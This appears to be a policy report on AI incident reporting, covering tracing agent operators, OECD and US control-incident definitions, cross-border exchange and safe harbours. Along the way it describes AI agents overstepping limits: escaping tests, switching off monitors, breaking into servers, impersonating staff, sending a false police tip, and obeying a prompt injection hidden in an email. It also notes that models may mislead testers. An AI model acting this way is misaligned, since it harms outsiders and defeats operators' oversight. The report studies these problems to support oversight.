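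Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make the case for reporting by more than frontier developers. They work with the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, and wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act. Their argument has several parts:

- A threshold based on computing power says little about the danger of an agent. Its autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use are better guides.
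- Developers of open-weight models cannot observe most incidents, so reporting should extend along the whole chain of firms that deploy a model.
- Training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and there is no reliable method for preventing this.
- Reports will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reporting and for the analysis that follows.
- The RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, so the state should make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

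In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released something similar, the model's developer would not see the attack and so would have nothing to report. The first useful reports would come from the owners of infected machines and the security firms they called.

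Matias and Zhang also cite a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,000 agent tools, the software that agents use to do things. Half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many of the downloaded agents supported finance and business operations.

These figures count downloads, some of which may be unused. They do not show how many of the agents ran on open-weight models or how many caused trouble. But they do show that a reporting system limited to a few large developers would leave out many of the people who decide what agents are allowed to do.

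The strongest argument for the present thresholds is that they are easy to check. Two accountants could agree on whether a company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but might argue for a long time over whether an agent is "autonomous". Wider reporting would also burden small firms, since a small shop can't reasonably be expected to write a root-cause analysis.

New York could keep the computing threshold for developers and add a simpler test for firms that deploy agents. For example, a firm might have to report when its agent, against instructions and without a person's approval, spends money, sends messages or changes files on other people's systems. A short form would be enough at first, and the state could ask for more detail when several firms described the same problem.

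### Finding out whose agent it was

All these duties depend on someone being able to trace an agent's action to its operator, the person or firm that set it to work, and at present the victim often cannot.

Suppose a museum finds that an AI agent has altered pages on its website. The museum's log contains an IP address and a time. The address may lead to a cloud company, which can look up the customer that rented the machine. That customer may be an application maker with 10,000 users, which has to find the user whose agent was active at that moment. To trace the agent, every company in the chain must have kept its records and be willing or legally obliged to search them. If one company is abroad and another deletes its logs after a week, the museum can't identify the user.

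Outsiders have only clues to work from. Transluce, an AI research organisation, publishes reports of agents seen on the public internet. An October 2026 entry in its *Incident Investigations* describes what may be agents searching five archives of historical newspapers, and lists the model and operator as unknown. In another entry from the same day, volunteers could name the models, which included versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok. Those names are useful to the developers, but they do not identify the operator, because thousands of people may be using the same model.

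Fortune (2026) reported that researchers studying the agents on the German website noticed the activity stop soon after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. They had to infer from this that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. The inference was reasonable, but a regulator could not fine a company on that basis alone.

Individuals have even less chance of finding the operator. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, The Shamblog's author describes a public attack on him by an agent he calls untraceable. He sees no way to correct its behaviour and points out that the big AI companies' safety measures do not help with open models on people's own computers.

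GovAI's proposal to make agents easier to trace would help most here if the identification were hard to fake. Agents that impersonated Epoch AI's staff could just as easily put a false name on a label. A digital signature would be harder to fake. A trusted body would check the operator's identity and issue a secret key, the operator's software would use the key to sign each request, and the website could verify the signature. The operator would have to keep the key out of the agent's reach, or the agent could misuse it.

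The system would work equally well with open-weight models because the key would belong to the operator. To protect people with good reasons for anonymity, the website could record a number instead of the operator's name, and the issuing body could reveal the name to an investigator after an incident.

Criminals would not sign their requests, and many harmless users would not bother. Websites could respond by letting unsigned agents read public pages but not submit forms or change anything. This would not stop an agent from publishing a defamatory article on its operator's own website, where no one else checks for a signature.

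## Shared incident definitions and exchange between governments

Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach through an inbox meant for the public because nobody had set up a channel for warning another country's government about an AI incident. Such a channel needs shared definitions, and companies and officials must trust it enough to use it. So far there are two sets of definitions, one from the OECD and one from the US government, and most of the channels are still proposals.

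### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates events that caused harm from events that could have. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health,
- disruption of critical infrastructure,
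- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. This includes near misses as well as events that never came close to causing harm. The list of harms resembles the EU AI Act's, except that a disruption need not be serious or irreversible.

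*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the definitions as the basis for a common reporting form. The form draws on three OECD sources (its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls and its incident monitor) and on the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs. Of the 88 possible fields in these four sources, the form keeps ten that appeared in at least three of them. It adds 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

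Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are optional.

This makes the form easy to fill in but poorly suited to exchanging reports between governments. Somebody could report the Medicare breach as "AI agent enters government website", attach a news article and leave out when it happened, where, and whose agent it was. If a second report arrived from another country, an official might not be able to tell whether it described the same event.

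Some of the leniency is justified because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, including victims, and a victim may not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know for five days. But a victim normally knows the country and at least roughly the date, and a developer knows its own model. Perset and colleagues expect some users of the form to make more fields compulsory, so a government could require the date and country from everyone and the model's name from developers.

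The form also has room for only one date, that of the first known occurrence, so readers of completed forms can't tell whether companies were slow to notice incidents or slow to disclose them. Two more fields would fix this, one for the date the developer detected the event and one for the date it told those affected.

The OECD already counts incidents through its AI Incidents Monitor, which finds them in news reports from well-known outlets. The monitor therefore has worldwide coverage without needing any company's cooperation, but it can't include an incident until a journalist reports it. The Medicare breach could not have appeared until late September, and the monitor will never record an incident that stays out of the press. A rising count may reflect more harm from AI or more press interest in it.

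The OECD planned to improve the data by letting people submit incidents directly. Its staff presented the submission form as a way to align reporting before countries built their own schemes, because changing those schemes later would be expensive. The European Commission wants its incident monitoring to fit the OECD's framework where possible. The United States has since taken a different approach.

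### The American definition of a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government systems, and CISA defends civilian networks and infrastructure. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the guidance is about systems that exist now. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

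Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm when it shouldn't, may cause a control incident without any hacking.

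A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Hoefer thinks these definitions could become a shared vocabulary for policymakers, and points out that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure.

The definition is useful but far from an operational standard. It sensibly covers "implicit" limits as well as explicit ones, since no operator can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Anthropic had not forbidden its model to submit forms when the model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, yet any reasonable person would say the tip broke an implicit limit. In a less obvious case, two reviewers could easily disagree about what the operator had implied. They could also disagree about what counts as "significant". The agencies have left a common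 severity scale for future work and ask each company to set its own criteria for now.

One of the agencies, the NSA (2026), has already described control incidents differently from the guidance. In a press release on 20 October, it wrote that they involve significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An escape that a company contained on its own computers might not meet that description, though it plainly meets the one in the guidance. Companies should follow the guidance, but some of their staff will read only the press release.

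The OECD and American definitions differ because they have different purposes. The OECD wants to know how AI is hurting people around the world, so its definition starts with harm. The American agencies want engineers to notice a loss of control before it hurts anybody, so theirs starts with the agent's behaviour. The difference is not the result of ignorance, since an official from NIST and another from the US AI Safety Institute were among the four co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on incidents.

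### Three events under both vocabularies

The table applies both sets of terms to three invented events. The last is the earlier example of the Brazilian shopkeepers.

| Event | OECD | US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Contained escape.** During a test, an agent switches off its monitor and gets into another of the company's own servers. Staff stop it an hour later, before it does any damage | Hazard | Control incident |
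| **Wrong dose.** A nurse asks a hospital chatbot about a medicine. It gives the wrong dose, and a patient becomes seriously ill | Incident | Neither a control incident nor a near miss |
| **Hidden instruction.** An office assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email and sends several hundred customer files to a stranger | Incident | Cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident |

The contained escape hurt nobody, so the OECD would call it at most a hazard. The chatbot only answered a question and broke no limits, so the American definition doesn't cover that event, even though it was the only one of the three that put someone's life in danger. The office assistant did something its owner never wanted, but it was following an attacker's hidden instruction, which the agencies still treat as an instruction.

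An OECD official would therefore count two incidents, while an American official would count one control incident, the event the OECD official had left out. If each government published its total, the figures would have no event in common.

The two lists overlap when an agent escapes its limits and harms an outsider. The Hugging Face break-in looks like such a case, since the OECD's monitor classed it as an incident and the agents had left their test environment without being instructed to.

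The definitions also differ on near misses. If the agent in the first event had tried and failed to switch off its monitor, the event would probably be a near miss under the American guidance instead of a control incident. Under the OECD's terms, it would be a hazard whether or not the attempt succeeded. An American official who received a list of OECD hazards therefore could not tell how many involved agents that had got past their controls. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "hazard" in yet another sense, for a flaw in a system before any event has taken place.

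Governments could avoid most of this confusion by exchanging the facts and letting each recipient choose the label. A recipient could apply either vocabulary if it knew what harm followed, if any, what harm could plausibly have followed, whether the operator, an attacker or nobody told the agent to do it, and whether the agent got past a control. The OECD's form already covers harm in detail and has a question about intentional misuse, but no specific question about whether an agent defeated its operator's controls. Adding one would be much easier than persuading the OECD or the United States to give up its definition.

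### Evidence, and where to send it

The American guidance has ten practices covering the stages from preparation to reporting. According to Hoefer, it recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before restarting.

Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, which could save days. For example, a museum that finds an agent altering its website needs to reach someone at the developer who can stop the agent, and a customer-service form is a poor way to do that.

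The final practices cover notifying the affected parties, the government and the public. A company can send information about incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA, but it is less clear what happens to the information next. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists incident information sharing as an area for future work, along with the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. That division caused the trouble in Google's case.

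### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications. The next day, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the statement, which came a week before the voluntary guidance. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation but announced no penalties or means of enforcement, as *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted.

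"Immediately" also needs a starting point. A company might start counting when an automated alert goes off, when an engineer confirms it, or when lawyers agree that the event is an "incident". In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the victim at least 29 days after recording the breach, and it could have described much of that time as checking the facts.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120-day clock started at that meeting, it will run out around mid-February 2027.

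Michael's process will have a wider scope than the guidance because the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into breaking its rules. Jailbreaks are not control incidents. A company might need to report a jailbreak under the White House's process, report a contained escape under the voluntary guidance, and work out whether either belongs in a report to California. Michael could help by adopting the guidance's definitions, adding jailbreaks and stolen models as separate categories, and naming one office to receive all reports.

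Putting a senior defence official in charge should get the process attention inside the government and may make American companies less inclined to ignore it. But officials could classify reports that enter a defence or intelligence channel, making them harder to share with other countries, for example with a health agency in Australia. The process should allow somebody to write an unclassified warning within hours, even if the full report is classified.

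### Following a report abroad

Suppose the Singapore firm that built the office assistant discovers that it has leaked the shopkeepers' files. The firm wants to warn Brazil, where the victims are, and other countries where people use the same Canadian model. These are the main routes now under discussion or in use:

| Route | What people would share | With whom | Protection | Used yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
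| Singapore's proposed pilot | Serious failures and near misses that users of AI encounter | Countries that choose to join | Not settled, but it should respect security and commercial secrets | No |
| Finland and Norway's expert talks | Ideas for improving AI safety and security | Interested countries | None announced | Planned, with no timetable |
| US–China channel | AI incidents | The two governments | No public terms | No known use |
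| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six American developers | Limits on how recipients may use the information | Yes, since 2025 |

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports between countries on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, test them, and decide whether a larger scheme was workable.

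The proposal's best feature is that it would collect reports from governments, businesses and other users of AI. Most information about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers, who miss much of what users see. The pilot could also cover events that no law requires anyone to report, such as the leak of the customer files, but the warning would reach the shopkeepers only if Brazil joined.

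Finland and Norway said after the meeting that experts from interested countries would consider ways to improve AI safety and security. They did not say that anyone had accepted Singapore's pilot. Less than two weeks later, both countries signed the Paris Declaration, whose parties promised only to explore whether an incident-reporting mechanism would help, so the experts could take up that task too.

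In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so the channel could matter a great deal, though mostly in a crisis, and it would do little to help with, for example, a leak in Brazil.

If an American company's AI agent left a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity firm, Chinese officials could reasonably mistake this for an attack by the US government. A phone call within hours might prevent retaliation, but only if the Chinese side had a reason to believe the American explanation. The American official could give the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses the agent used, which Chinese engineers could check against their own records. The Chinese side would also have to take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot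 down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

Such a call would not show other developers how to prevent the next escape. They would need a detailed account of the cause, which neither government would be keen to give the other.

**The Frontier Model Forum.** The only route in the table with a record of use is between companies, with no governments involved. The Forum is an industry body whose members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

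They share information of three kinds:

- weaknesses in models, such as a new way round their safeguards,
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

A recipient may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents. The members are competitors, so without such limits one company could use another's disclosure of a weakness to improve its own products, and the exchange might also break competition law. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to address both risks.

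The Frontier Model Forum says the first year brought concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged. The agreement is also better suited to sharing information about the weakness behind an incident than about the incident itself. A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions would qualify as a weakness, but members might not be interested in the several hundred Brazilians who had lost their files. The developer in the example is Canadian, so it would be outside the scheme and would not receive the warning in any case.

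The Forum hopes to bring in other developers and share some information with governments. For now, the Singapore firm would do best to email the shopkeepers, the Canadian developer and Brazil's authorities itself, much as OpenAI did with Australia.

### What working exchange needed in other fields

Wei and Heim looked at how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have reporting arrangements that go beyond independent databases. In AI, the independent databases have little support from companies and governments, and most of the biggest contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Dams offer a better model, with a national directory of incidents that combines records from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

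The industries also tend to collect reports from many kinds of people. For example, researchers have estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of about 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in the database and add details to another 7% that somebody else had filed. A system that accepted reports only from pilots would have missed some collisions and recorded less about others.

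AI incident exchange is unlikely to reach 91% soon. Pilots know when they hit a goose, but OpenAI's agent was inside an Australian server for some time before anyone at the company noticed. Asking several groups to report would still make sense for AI. Irregular could have reported the Gemini intrusions, Epoch AI could report agents on its site, and a hospital could report a chatbot's dangerous advice. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, while the US reporting system for medicines is a single system with different forms for different people. Small countries would probably prefer a single system, since each extra programme needs staff.

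These lessons come from one country, whose government can tell most of the participants what to do. Finance is a better test of exchange across borders, because a large bank may have to report the same computer failure to regulators on several continents.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, published a shared dictionary of cyber terms in 2018, recommendations for making reporting rules more alike in 2023, and a common format for incident reports in April 2025. The format, known as FIRE, defines each item of information once, so that "time of detection" means the same to every regulator. It also separates the first report from later ones, so a bank can report a failure before it knows the cause. Software can read the reports, which saves staff from typing the same facts into several forms.

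Under FIRE, each regulator still decides which failures a bank must report and how quickly, and chooses how much of the format to adopt. That is probably why regulators with such different powers, including American and Chinese ones, could work on it together. Governments could do the same for AI, agreeing on a common reporting form before they agree on which incidents must be reported.

Negotiators should expect this to take a while. The FSB needed more than six years to get from a dictionary to a finished format, even though financial companies already had supervisors with the power to demand reports. Most countries have no such supervisor for frontier AI, so even a perfect form would have no authority to receive it. The OECD form could still save negotiators some time if they add the missing dates and the question about controls.

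Governments can adopt a common reporting form without agreeing on what the reports are for. Jason Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers who want to harmonise cyber reporting need to tie it to public purposes. The same applies to AI, because each purpose requires different information. A company warning victims needs to send a few facts within hours. Engineers need a full account to learn from, which may take weeks. Officials who want to punish negligence need evidence that will stand up in court. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs.

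### Candour and liability

The most useful incident report explains what failed, who knew about it and when, and which safeguard should have caught it. Hoefer notes that such a report would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Shareholders may soon want to read these reports too, since Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

This can discourage honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is fined €10 million if it reports an incident and €20 million if it hides one and the regulator finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding the incident costs €4 million on average, which is less than the fine for reporting it. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the regulator could raise the fine for hiding an incident above €50 million, detect more than half of hidden incidents, or reduce the fine for companies that report promptly to, say, €2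 million.

The last option is a safe harbour, the legal protection for early and candid reports that GovAI wants governments to try. Aviation has used one since the 1970s. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

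Much of the scheme's value comes from having reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. AI regulators have not always separated receiving reports from punishing those who send them. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports and is part of the Commission, which can fine the companies that send them. NIST would be the obvious US equivalent of NASA, because it writes standards and does not prosecute anyone. A company might be less frank if its report also went to the NSA or a defence official.

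American cybersecurity law has a different kind of safe harbour. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government. The protection is temporary, and *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure companies have asked Congress to renew it for ten more years, partly because of threats from AI. The law would suit the hidden instruction in the shopkeepers' email, which came from an attacker, but it fits a contained escape much less well because the company would be describing its own agent's behaviour.

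The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies would tell each other less about weaknesses if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to a regulator. It also thinks that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting does, and that deadlines should leave time for analysis. The warning is reasonable, although the Forum's members have an interest in keeping mandatory rules narrow because they would have to obey them. A sensible rule would be that sharing information with other companies neither creates a duty to report nor removes an existing one.

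Deadlines are easier to reconcile with careful analysis than the Forum suggests. A company can send a short notice on the first day and explain the cause later, as banks can under FIRE. Waiting also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as OpenAI's mistaken email to Services Australia showed.

Safe harbours are harder to design across borders because one government's promise doesn't bind another. If a company reported candidly to NIST under American protection, NIST might pass the report to the European Commission, which could use it to fine the company. Anticipating this, the company's lawyers would advise it to disclose less. Governments that exchange reports would therefore have to agree on what the recipient may do with them. A workable rule would let the Commission open its own investigation and demand its own documents, but not use the shared report as evidence.

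For the related problem of leaks, officials can already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a simple set of labels with which cybersecurity teams in many countries show how widely a document may be shared. The American guidance is labelled "TLP:CLEAR", which means that anyone may pass it on. The strictest label, red, restricts information to the people who receive it directly. The labels have no legal force, so they could not stop a court from demanding a report, but governments would not have to invent a new system.

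Only some parts of a report need this protection. Services Australia had to know what the agent had reached, but not which OpenAI engineer missed the warning signs. Governments could require companies to send, immediately and without conditions, the facts a victim needs, and reserve the safe harbour for the explanation that follows.
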